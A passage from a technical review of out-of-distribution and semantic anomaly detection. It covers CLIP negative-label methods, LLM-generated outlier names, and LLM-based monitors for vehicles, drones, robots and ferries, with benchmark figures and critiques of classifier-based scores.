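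Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why many labels help. They assume that each negative label matches an ID image with probability p₁ and an OOD image with a higher probability p₂, independently of the other labels. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, then with 100 labels an ID image gets one match on average and an OOD image gets two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two sets of counts hardly overlap.

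Real labels aren't independent, and adding more of them eventually makes detection worse. On the ImageNet benchmark, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 36.1% with 1,000 labels, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. As the list grows, it includes words closer to the ID classes, and these words match ID images more often. Even 10,000 randomly chosen words gave 34.7%, against 43.9% for MCM in the same study, so a large part of the improvement comes from giving CLIP other labels to match images against.

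### Lookalikes from a language model

Words far from every class are unlikely to include the inputs that cause the most confusion. Cao and colleagues instead ask an LLM what might be mistaken for the known classes. Their method, Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE), is named after the training method that uses example outliers, but it needs only the names of possible outliers and no training. They wrote three prompts:

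- **Far-OOD.** The LLM sorts the known classes into broad categories by appearance. It then lists classes that look like these categories but have no direct relation to them.
- **Near-OOD.** For each known class, the LLM suggests three visually similar categories that do not belong to the same primary group.
- **Fine-grained.** The known classes are all of one type, such as birds. The LLM lists other species that are not in the data set.

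In the main tests, GPT-3.5 generated 500 names for each of the far-OOD and fine-grained prompts. The results are averages over three sets of generated names.

CLIP then computes probabilities over the known and generated names together, and the score subtracts a penalty for the best-matching outlier:

EOE score = (largest probability of a known class) − β × (largest probability of an outlier label)

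Cao and colleagues set β to 0.25. In the fox example at a temperature of 0.01, "cat" has a probability of 0.018 and "fox" 0.98, so the score is 0.018 − 0.25 × 0.98, or about −0.23. A clear photo of a cat would score close to 1.

The table shows the FPR95 of EOE and of two methods that use only the names of the known classes, MCM and the maximum similarity without a softmax. The last column shows the result when Cao and colleagues gave CLIP the actual names of the OOD classes, which nobody would have in practice.

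| Test | MCM | Maximum similarity | EOE | Actual OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, cars, food and pets, against Places | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet against Places | 44.7% | 63.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet against textures | 57.9% | 86.6% | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Near-OOD, two small subsets of ImageNet | 11.2% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Fine-grained, half the classes of each type unknown | 68.7% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 40.0% |

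EOE had the lowest FPR95 in every row, excluding the column that uses the actual outlier names. In the easiest test, the maximum similarity did almost as well, though it uses no outlier names. But it did much worse than MCM on ImageNet, so the overall level of CLIP's similarities is useful for some tasks and misleading for others.

The last column suggests that the choice of names is often the main obstacle. In the near-OOD test, CLIP separated the two groups almost perfectly when given the actual names, but EOE closed only about a fifth of the gap between MCM and that result. On textures, EOE closed almost none of the gap. In the fine-grained tests, CLIP itself also limits performance, since even the actual names left an FPR95 of 61% for birds and 58% for cars.

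A generated name can help detect outliers even when it is wrong. In one test, the LLM suggested "submarine", and CLIP matched photos of steam locomotives to it, so the detector flagged them as OOD. Prompts that asked for visually dissimilar or arbitrary classes worked worse than the original prompt. The choice of LLM seemed to matter less. In a small test with ten known classes, LLaMA 2 7B and Claude 2 gave a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5.

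The prompts also require some knowledge of the outliers, because the user has to decide in advance whether to expect near, far or fine-grained ones. Cao and colleagues found, though, that the far-OOD prompt alone still beat MCM in most cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that researchers usually call these methods zero-shot because they use no images from the task, even though some of them have textual information about the outliers.

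### Negative labels that match familiar images

A badly chosen label can make a detector reject exactly the images it should accept. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) give several examples in *NegRefine*, all from CSP, a 2024 extension of NegLabel:

- A photo of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy".
- A beach had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "costa rica", although the photo was not taken there.
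- A bee on a flower had a similarity of 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower".

The ranking rule helps explain the daisy example. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the 5th percentile is the distance to roughly the 50th closest class name, so a word can be nearly identical to one class and still count as far away. CLIP also tends to give specific names a higher similarity than general ones. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem in one near-OOD test, where they had to remove generated names that were too similar to the known ones.

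NegRefine cleans the list of negative labels by prompting an LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, to check whether each label is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten most similar ID classes. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about 24% of the list. Ansari and colleagues found WordNet's own category hierarchy unreliable because, for example, it puts "daisy" and "african daisy" at the same level.

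Removing labels does not solve the problem of the bee, since the photo really does show a flower. For such cases, NegRefine joins an ID name y and a negative label n into one phrase and checks whether the phrase fits the image better than the negative label alone:

multi-matching score = max over pairs of e^(sim("y and n")/τ) / (e^(sim("y and n")/τ) + e^(sim(n)/τ))

The similarity rose from 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower" to 0.344 for "bee and tickseed sunflower", which gives this pair a score of 0.92. If the image had no bee, adding "bee" should raise the similarity much less. NegRefine adds twice the multi-matching score to the NegLabel score.

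Ansari and colleagues also changed the test images. An earlier manual check had found that 59.5% of a sample from Places and 25.6% of a sample from the textures set showed something from an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly accepted 95% of those images would have an FPR95 of at least 57% on Places, but EOE had 30% in the results above. Part of EOE's apparent success must therefore come from rejecting scenes that contain a known object.

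On four cleaner OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 35.1% for NegLabel, 34.5% for CSP and 30.1% for NegRefine. Adding only the filter to CSP lowered its average to 31.9%, and adding only the multi-matching score lowered it to 31.7%. The hardest set was NINCO, which was designed as a more reliable test for ImageNet detectors. NegRefine accepted 62% of its images as in-distribution, compared with 69% for NegLabel and CSP.

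These methods handle some covariate shifts well, although such shifts often caused errors in the older scores. When Ansari and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photos with sketches of the same classes and reset the threshold, the average FPR95 rose only from 35.1% to 36.6% for NegLabel and from 30.1% to 33.8% for NegRefine. The weak point may be the text, since *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that detectors built on vision-language models withstand common image noise but are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

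### The trade between near-OOD and far-OOD

NegLabel's results also depend on which words it leaves out from the start. For ImageNet, it excludes words for animals and food because many of the classes are animals or food. Lee, Chen and Wu (2025) tested this choice in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Excluding the words raised the AUROC on the usual ImageNet benchmark from 0.934 to 0.943, but lowered it on near-OOD images from 0.808 to 0.739.

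The fox example shows why. An unfamiliar animal closely resembles the known animals, so only another animal's name is likely to match it better than their names do. But such names also match familiar animals, which increases false alarms. A list of distant words therefore causes fewer false alarms on ID images but is less useful for detecting the hardest OOD images.

Lee and colleagues keep the animal and food words and try to choose among them more carefully:

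1. An LLM groups the ID classes into broader classes.
2. The LLM also writes short descriptions of the backgrounds where each broader class usually appears.
3. The text encoder computes embeddings of both, and the method subtracts the background embedding from the class embedding.
4. The negative labels are the WordNet words least similar to the results.

The method was tested on a version of OpenOOD that adds altered images of the known classes to the ID data. The table gives the FPR95.

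| Method | Images per class used for training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| NegLabel | 0 | 77.0% | 28.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, names only | 0 | 66.5% | 32.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, with training | 16 | 51.4% | 17.4% |

Without training, the new method detected near-OOD images better than NegLabel did but far-OOD images slightly worse, so it shifted the trade-off between the two without removing it. Similarly, longer background descriptions helped near-OOD detection, while shorter ones helped on the usual benchmark.

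The last row counts against the view that class names can replace training data. It comes from a version that uses 16 labelled photos per class to adjust the inputs to CLIP's two encoders, and treats random crops that contain little of the main object as outliers. Training took a little over three hours on one graphics card and cut both error rates substantially. Class names may be enough to start a detector, but a team with even a few photos would probably benefit from using them.

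### Showing pictures to the language model

An LLM given only the word "husky" must rely on what it learned in training about how a husky looks. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal LLM, which accepts images as well as text. Its method, MM-OOD, works differently for the two kinds of outlier.

For near-OOD detection, the method finds the most typical photo of each ID class, the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the class average. The multimodal LLM receives this photo with the class name and suggests lookalikes. For a husky, one example answer in the prompt lists a gray wolf, a black stone and a red panda. This branch needs ID photos, so it no longer relies on class names alone.

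For far-OOD detection, photos of the known classes made the results worse, because the model kept suggesting things close to them. Xu and colleagues replaced them with artificial images of outliers:

1. An LLM sorts the known classes into broad categories, and the multimodal LLM proposes an outlier label.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws a picture of that outlier.
3. The multimodal LLM looks at the picture and proposes a final label further from the known classes.

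In the near-OOD tests, the average FPR95 was 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for EOE and 7.4% for MCM in the same study. The photos seem to help, although CLIP given the actual OOD class names had a much lower FPR95 of 0.2%.

The far-OOD results are much less convincing. With birds, cars, food and pets as ID classes, the average FPR95 fell from 1.65% for EOE to 1.43%, but maximum similarity reached 1.59% without any outlier names. In a test on birds, random words from WordNet gave 4.3% and the generated labels gave 3.9%, so the longer procedure added little.

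On ImageNet, the best average for MM-OOD was 57.3%, about one point better than EOE in the same comparison. Both results were worse than the 30.1% that Cao and colleagues had reported for EOE on the same four OOD sets, and worse than their 42.8% for MCM, which uses no outlier labels. Some of the difference may be because Xu and colleagues generated their labels with LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters.

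### An outlier nobody named

The weakness of all these methods is that the list may contain nothing that resembles the input. If the closest outlier label had a similarity of only 0.20 to the fox photo, the known classes would keep 98% of the probability, and the detector would accept the fox. Some unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a faulty camera, are also hard to cover with a list of object names.

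Supporters reply that a label only has to be closer to the image than the known classes are. If the list contained "wolf" instead of "fox", with a similarity of 0.26, the known classes would together get about 13% of the probability, which might still be low enough to flag the image as an outlier. The submarine and the steam locomotive are a real example. But an approximate name is less likely to work when the outlier is very close to a known class, and EOE did much worse on the fine-grained tests.

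Another response is to use richer text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) replaces class names with positive and negative visual descriptions of each known class, written by an LLM. Le, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *DualCnst* that adding more text ignores useful visual evidence, so they use both. However, an LLM can only describe classes it understands, so Cao and colleagues suggest first asking it whether it knows the ID categories and using MCM if it does not. Specialised images, such as medical scans, are therefore a harder test.

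*OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses no outlier names. It takes 256 random crops of each image, keeps those that CLIP assigns to the same class as the whole image, and combines the 20 clearest into a new embedding. It then uses optimal transport to compare a whole batch of images with the ID names.

The method gives every image the same amount of weight and divides it among the class names so that each name receives the same total. Within those limits, it looks for an overall assignment that sends weight to similar names. An image looks familiar if much of its weight goes to one name and little goes to dissimilar names.

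On the usual ImageNet benchmark, OT-DETECTOR had an average FPR95 of 23.7%, against 25.4% for NegLabel and 30.1% for EOE. Its advantage was much larger in a harder test with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten similar classes as OOD, where it had an FPR95 of 22.6%, compared with 40.2% for NegLabel, 66.4% for MCM and 68.7% for EOE. In that test, EOE, which uses outlier names suggested by an LLM, did slightly worse than MCM, which uses no outlier names.

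But Liu and colleagues chose the balance between the two parts of the score separately for each OOD set, which requires examples of the outliers. With the best single setting for all four sets of the ImageNet benchmark, the average would be about 24.8%, less than one point better than NegLabel. An image's score also depends on the rest of its batch, because the method has to assign every class name a share of the batch. The same photo could be accepted in one batch and flagged as an outlier in another, which would be hard to accept in a system that has to judge each input as it arrives.

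## The view that a language model can judge unfamiliar situations itself

Some researchers propose asking an LLM directly instead of using a list of outlier labels. They describe the task in ordinary words, give the LLM the input, and ask whether anything is out of place and why. This approach doesn't require collecting examples or choosing a distance score.

Letting an LLM judge unfamiliar situations itself would, if it works, change the detection procedure more than embeddings or outlier labels do. Those methods measure how unusual an input is, but many unusual inputs are harmless and some dangerous ones look ordinary. Supporters argue that an LLM has learned enough about the world to tell harmless inputs from dangerous ones, as a person could.

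### What language models do in a detector

Xu and Ding write that LLMs have "fundamentally changed the learning paradigm" of anomaly and OOD detection. They divide the methods into two groups. In the first, the model is the detector, and either answers a prompt or compares images with text, as CLIP does. In the second, the LLM generates output that helps a detector, such as embeddings, outlier labels or explanations.

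Most of the OOD methods in their survey keep a score and a threshold. EOE, for example, uses an LLM to suggest labels, but CLIP still computes the score. The claim of a new paradigm therefore rests mainly on prompting, which has two steps:

prompt = template(instructions, input)

verdict = parse(LLM(prompt))

The template combines the instructions with the input, and the parser extracts the verdict from the reply. If the LLM accepts only text, another model must first describe the image or video.

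Xu and Ding observed that researchers used prompting mostly for anomaly detection and had not yet widely adopted it for OOD detection. This has partly changed. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) gave multimodal LLMs an image and 200 ImageNet class names, and asked for a confidence value for each class and for the option "none of these classes". They then applied a softmax to all the values and used the highest result among the known classes as the score.

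| Model | Usable answers | AUROC, NINCO (near-OOD) | AUROC, all OOD images | FPR95, all OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.921 | 0.885 | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 92% | 0.890 | 0.857 | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 0.722 | 0.737 | 49.0% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97% | 0.723 | 0.741 | 100% |
| OpenCLIP (no prompting) | 100% | 0.853 | 0.835 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o did clearly better than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. But the scores leave out unusable answers, such as those that skipped some classes, and a working system would still have to handle those images. The FPR95 of 100% for InternVL2-76B probably comes from tied scores. If more than 5% of ID images share the lowest score, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept every image.

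Kim and colleagues also found that the models tended to avoid answers outside the listed classes, even when they could recognize the object. To address this, they had the model first suggest similar and dissimilar concepts for each image, then added these to the list of classes. This helped GPT-4o mainly with near-OOD images.

By 2026, researchers often prompted models to monitor robots, vehicles and video, but they usually called the task anomaly or failure detection. In image OOD detection, language models still assist a separate detector rather than judge the images themselves. For example, the 2026 method of Xu and colleagues uses a multimodal LLM to propose outlier labels.

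### Familiar objects in a misleading setting

The best argument for asking an LLM comes from scenes in which every object is familiar. A Tesla on an open road once detected a stream of traffic lights because it was following a truck loaded with unlit ones. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the car identified the objects correctly but did not account for their setting.

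In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such scenes semantic anomalies. They argue that even a perfect measure of the vision system's uncertainty could miss them, because uncertainty should be low for a clearly visible traffic light. Adding "traffic light" to a list of outlier labels would not help either, since most traffic lights are real.

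Their monitor works as follows:

1. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT searches the camera image for phrases that combine an object with a setting, such as "near the road".
2. The matching phrases become a list of what the car sees.
3. A prompt tells the LLM to act as the car's fault monitor and answer four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe maneuver.
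4. The LLM labels each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or an anomaly.

The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon. The example labels this an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

### Results in driving

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The anomalies were stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. The researchers compared the LLM with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is.

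| Monitor | Anomalies caught | Ordinary observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with OWL-ViT's descriptions | 92% | 22% |
| LLM with correct descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

The LLM caught far more anomalies than the other two, and most of its mistakes came from errors in the descriptions. For example, OWL-ViT sometimes labeled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the LLM then raised a false alarm.

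The false alarms would make the monitor unusable on its own. At two checks per second, a rate of 22% means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. At ordinary traffic lights, the LLM flagged 46% of observations. Even with correct descriptions, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every six seconds.

The way Elhafsi and colleagues counted also raises the detection rate. They counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms separately for each observation. In the episodes with anomalies, the LLM's false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that flagged observations at random at that rate would detect 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks. The other two monitors were scored the same way, so the counting does not explain the LLM's lead over them.

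In a separate test, the monitors had to notice when the car's object detector made a mistake. SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes and the LLM only 9%, although their false alarm rates were similar (46% and 42%). An LLM that receives only a description of the scene is unlikely to notice a mistake in the car's vision system. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using the two kinds of monitor together.

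Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a similar procedure to 12 real driving failures. The results show little about unfamiliar situations, because the object detector's vocabulary already described the failures, with phrases such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The test also had no normal scenes, so it could not measure false alarms. The four LLMs still gave widely different answers. Their confidence that a scene with a police officer directing traffic was an anomaly ranged from 5% to 85%.

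### Results with a robot arm

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether the LLM could predict the mistakes of a simulated robot arm that puts colored blocks into bowls. In 250 trials they added a neutral object to the table, and in another 250 they added one that looked like a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. They then asked the LLM whether the robot might confuse the added object with a block or a bowl.

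The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects, which agrees fairly well with human judgment. An autoencoder, a network that flags images it cannot reconstruct accurately, flagged 51% and 24%.

But the LLM's alarms did not predict whether the robot would fail, so knowing what might confuse a person is not enough to predict the errors of a particular machine. In the trials with lookalikes, the LLM raised an alarm before 83% of the robot's 136 failures and 90% of its 114 successes. With neutral objects, the figures were 15% and 16%. The robot failed in about 30% of trials even without an extra object, often by reaching for an empty part of the table.

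### AESOP: a fast detector and a slow one

An LLM that reasons step by step may also reply too late. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a three-part system called AESOP.

The first part is a fast detector that uses embeddings. Engineers describe the robot's past uneventful observations in words and store the embeddings of those descriptions. The simplest score is in effect the cosine distance from a new observation's embedding to the closest stored one, and the threshold is set to accept 95% of the past observations. The detector works with language models small enough to run on a drone.

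When the fast detector raises an alarm, it triggers the second part, an LLM that decides whether the anomaly matters. The LLM can let the robot continue or choose one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

The third part is a planner that keeps the fallbacks available while the LLM works. At every moment it computes a normal route and a route to each fallback. If uⁱ(t) is the control command at time t on the route to fallback i, and u⁰(t) is the command on the normal route, the planner requires:

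uⁱ(t) = u⁰(t) for every fallback i

uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k) for every pair of fallbacks i and j, while the LLM may still be working

Under the first condition, the next command never cuts off the plan's fallbacks. The second makes all the fallback routes begin the same way, so the drone doesn't have to choose between them before the LLM replies. In practice, the drone usually slows down after an alarm.

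Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time, provided the LLM replies before a set deadline. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the LLM's chosen fallback. It did so in 23% of cases with an earlier planner that ignored the LLM's delay, and in 15% with one that began planning a fallback only after the danger was known. The proof does not guarantee that the LLM chooses well or that the fast detector raises an alarm.

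Sinha and colleagues measured how long each part takes on a small computer suitable for a drone, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 running remotely.

| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Planning the routes | 0.023 s |
| Object detection (OWL-ViT) | 0.025 s |
| Embedding with MPNet (110 million parameters) | 0.028 s |
| Embedding with Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning | 3.1 s |
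| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s |

The simulation assumed that the LLM would reply within 1.5 seconds. The drone, flying at its average speed of 2.5 meters per second, would travel about 4 meters in that time, but 47 meters during an average GPT-4 reply. The deadline therefore has to match the response time of the LLM in use, and a longer deadline forces the drone to fly more cautiously.

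In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (90%) than when it had to answer immediately (79%). With step-by-step reasoning, it intervened in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

### Embeddings against prompts

AESOP also provides evidence against leaving the whole task to an LLM. Sinha and colleagues compared embeddings with direct prompting on the CARLA scenarios.

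| Monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | Text | 74% | 19% |
| Mistral embeddings | Text | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, step-by-step reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, stricter test | Image | 99% | 57% |

Mistral's embeddings did best, although their results depend on correct scene descriptions. Sinha and colleagues attribute the advantage of embeddings to the stored observations, which give the detector a record of what this robot has handled before. A prompt can hold only a small part of that experience.

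The last row shows this approach's weakness. In the stricter test, the stored images came only from routes where no anomaly appeared. CLIP flagged most ordinary views of the other routes because they looked slightly new. Older distance scores make the same mistake when they treat covariate shift as semantic shift.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that compares images without describing them in words. It uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million unlabeled images, which divides each image into 256 patches and computes an embedding for each. The detector compares these embeddings with those from uneventful drives and marks the parts of the image that have no close match. In a second version, a segmentation model outlines each object, and the detector averages the embeddings of the patches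 inside the outline. A filter then removes very small marked areas.

The table compares the second version with GPT-4o, which received the images and a prompt based on that of Elhafsi and colleagues.

| Scenario | GPT-4o: caught / false alarms | Object embeddings: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on trucks | 30% / 6% | 54% / 17% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 12% / 3% | 17% / 11% |
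| Strange objects | 62% / 8% | 37% / 18% |
| All | 33% / 3% | 44% / 17% |

These detection rates are much lower than those Elhafsi and colleagues reported, partly because Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately. GPT-4o was better at noticing an elephant or a robot, but worse at noticing unusual combinations, which LLMs are supposed to be good at.

Ronecker and colleagues describe the two detectors as comparable overall, with F1 scores of 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for the embeddings. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it depends on how common anomalies are in the test. If 1% of frames contained an anomaly, about 10% of GPT-4o's alarms would be correct, compared with 2.5% for the embeddings. GPT-4o would then be more practical, even though it misses more anomalies.

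It is also uncertain whether the embeddings capture the meaning of a scene. In some images of a truck carrying traffic lights, the first version marked only the truck. The truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which did not appear in the stored drives, so the first version may have reacted to a new vehicle rather than to the misplaced lights.

### From describing a hazard to choosing an action

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's approach to a small autonomous ferry in a Norwegian harbor. After an alarm, a vision-language model receives the camera image with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on the water. It chooses one or keeps the boat in place until a human operator takes over.

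The researchers tested the models on 40 scenes with diving flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a safe response, but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than six seconds. Another GPT-5 model gave these scores by comparing the answers with descriptions written by people.

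Choosing a path was harder, and even the best model chose one that human raters considered acceptable in only 68% of scenes. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50% of scenes, and always staying put in 45%. With 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 52% to 80%, so its advantage over the starboard rule is uncertain.

### What a written explanation adds

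Xu and Ding treat explanations as one of the main uses of LLMs, especially where safety matters. An operator who reads "diving flag ahead, people may be in the water" knows what to look for and can dismiss a false alarm more easily than one who sees only a distance score. In five trials with the ferry, operators preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted the hazard marked in the camera view.

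A language model can correctly flag an anomaly but give the wrong reason. Ronecker and colleagues describe an image of a truck carrying traffic lights that GPT-4o correctly labeled an anomaly. The model gave the truck's poor alignment as the reason, and mentioned the lights only to note that their color was unclear. A benchmark would count this as a success, but an operator who read the explanation would look for the wrong problem.

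Explanations can also sound sensible when the model has missed the hazard completely. Christensen and colleagues found that some of the worst answers still included advice to slow down or keep clear, which is reasonable in almost any harbor. The model had often mistaken a diving flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy.

A plausible explanation may not show why the model gave its verdict. Elhafsi and colleagues found that listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict in two of the driving scenes. The order should not matter, and an explanation about road safety would not reveal that it did. The LLM's reasons also often closely followed the worked examples in the prompt.

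Step-by-step reasoning can influence a model's verdict because the model writes it first, and the improvement in GPT-4's accuracy suggests that it does. Other systems request the verdict first, such as a robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) that requests a 0 or 1 for failure and then a short reason. Because the model generates text in order, the written reason cannot have influenced the number. In some video systems in Xu and Ding's survey, one component selects suspicious frames and an LLM that had no part in the selection explains them.

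An engineer can test an LLM's explanation by changing the detail it mentions. If the LLM's stated reason for flagging a truck is the traffic lights, removing the lights from the image should change the verdict.

### Tests with newer models

The models in the best-known experiments are old. Text-davinci-003 dates from 2022, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o have had several successors. Newer models process images directly and reason better, so the early error rates are a poor guide to their abilities. The tests from 2026 still show large errors, though not all in the same direction.

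*OpenClawBench* (2026) tested whether models could find anomalies in records of AI agents at work. About 15% of the records contained one. GPT-5.4 found 81% of them, but it flagged 42% of all records, and only about 29% of those it flagged contained an anomaly. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, found the same share of anomalies after fine-tuning on labeled records, and about 66% of the records it flagged contained one.

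Gemini made the opposite error on surveillance video. In one of its better settings in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026), about 90% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only about a quarter of the anomalies.

The model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, about driving scenes in which people behaved strangely. With four types of question, the model distinguished these scenes from normal ones no better than chance. When the question was about safety, it reported an anomaly every time.

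A monitor that outputs only "Normal" or "Anomaly", like the one for cars in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), has no threshold for engineers to adjust. Its balance between missed anomalies and false alarms depends on the model and the prompt's wording, so engineers still need labeled examples to measure how often it is wrong.

More detailed instructions can help considerably. In *OpenClawBench*, adding a guide to the types of anomaly raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.29 to 0.56 on records with human reference labels. But whoever writes the guide has to decide in advance what kinds of anomaly to expect.

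In *OLED* (2026), a monitor for robots, a language model writes the rules before the robot starts. A visual model then checks them as the robot works, for example to notice that a pen has slipped from the robot's gripper. According to the study, questions based only on the robot's instructions can overlook ways a task may go wrong, or treat a normal intermediate step as a failure.

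## The view that detection asks the wrong question

Every detector described so far, from softmax scores to prompted LLMs, is meant to determine whether an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not measure unfamiliarity at all. Jaeger and colleagues argue that most users instead need to know whether the model's prediction is wrong.

### What classifier scores measure

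Li and colleagues argue in a position paper at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, that any detector built from a classifier trained only on the ID classes is misspecified. A distance score measures how far an input's embedding is from the training embeddings, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so they expect that changing the formula won't fix the problem.

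Training a network only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what makes dogs different from both. Proponents of this view do not claim that OOD detection is inherently difficult, since anyone can see that a dog is neither a car nor a truck.

Two small experiments illustrate the problem. In one, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of new images correctly, but its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. In the other, a smaller network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

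A network needs little variety in its features to distinguish two or three classes, so these cases favor the argument. The larger test used 14 ImageNet classifiers and three sets of OOD images: textures, iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD, introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), contains photographs from a larger version of ImageNet whose subjects belong to none of the usual 1,000 classes. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the other logit scores, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

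Better networks did improve detection. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit fell from 85% with ResNet-18 to 45% with the largest version of the vision model DINOv2.

Logit scores can flag ID images and miss OOD ones because doubt about an image's label differs from doubt about its source. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes, which makes a classifier unsure even though they are ID. The detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, so detection was close to chance.

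### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Distance scores can fail because the network never learned a useful difference, or because it learned one that the score does not pick out. Li and colleagues separate these causes by giving a detector information that no real detector would have:

1. They train a linear classifier on embeddings of both ID and OOD images. One minus its AUROC on new images is the error from indistinguishable features.
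2. They find the main directions in which the ID and OOD embeddings vary, and compute the Mahalanobis distance in the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever works best. The improvement over the ordinary distance is the error from irrelevant features.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.75 for the ordinary distance, 0.87 for the distance in the selected directions, and 0.93 for the linear classifier. Then indistinguishable features account for 0.07 of the total error of 0.25, irrelevant features account for 0.12, and 0.06 is left over.

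Irrelevant features can make OOD inputs much harder to detect. For example, OOD inputs might differ from ID inputs by three standard deviations in one of an embedding's 100 independent directions and not at all in the other 99. Distance in the useful direction alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.97, but distance in all 100 would have an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other directions obscures the difference.

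On real networks, selecting the directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images, so an engineer who does not know what the OOD inputs will be cannot know which directions to keep.

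The same problem occurs in medical images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested whether detectors for a skin-lesion classifier could detect ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.77 for red ink, which resembles the color of the lesions, and 0.64 for green, purple and black ink. Removing five color-sensitive directions from the embeddings raised the AUROC for the other three colors to 0.76, but removing ten lowered it to 0.59.

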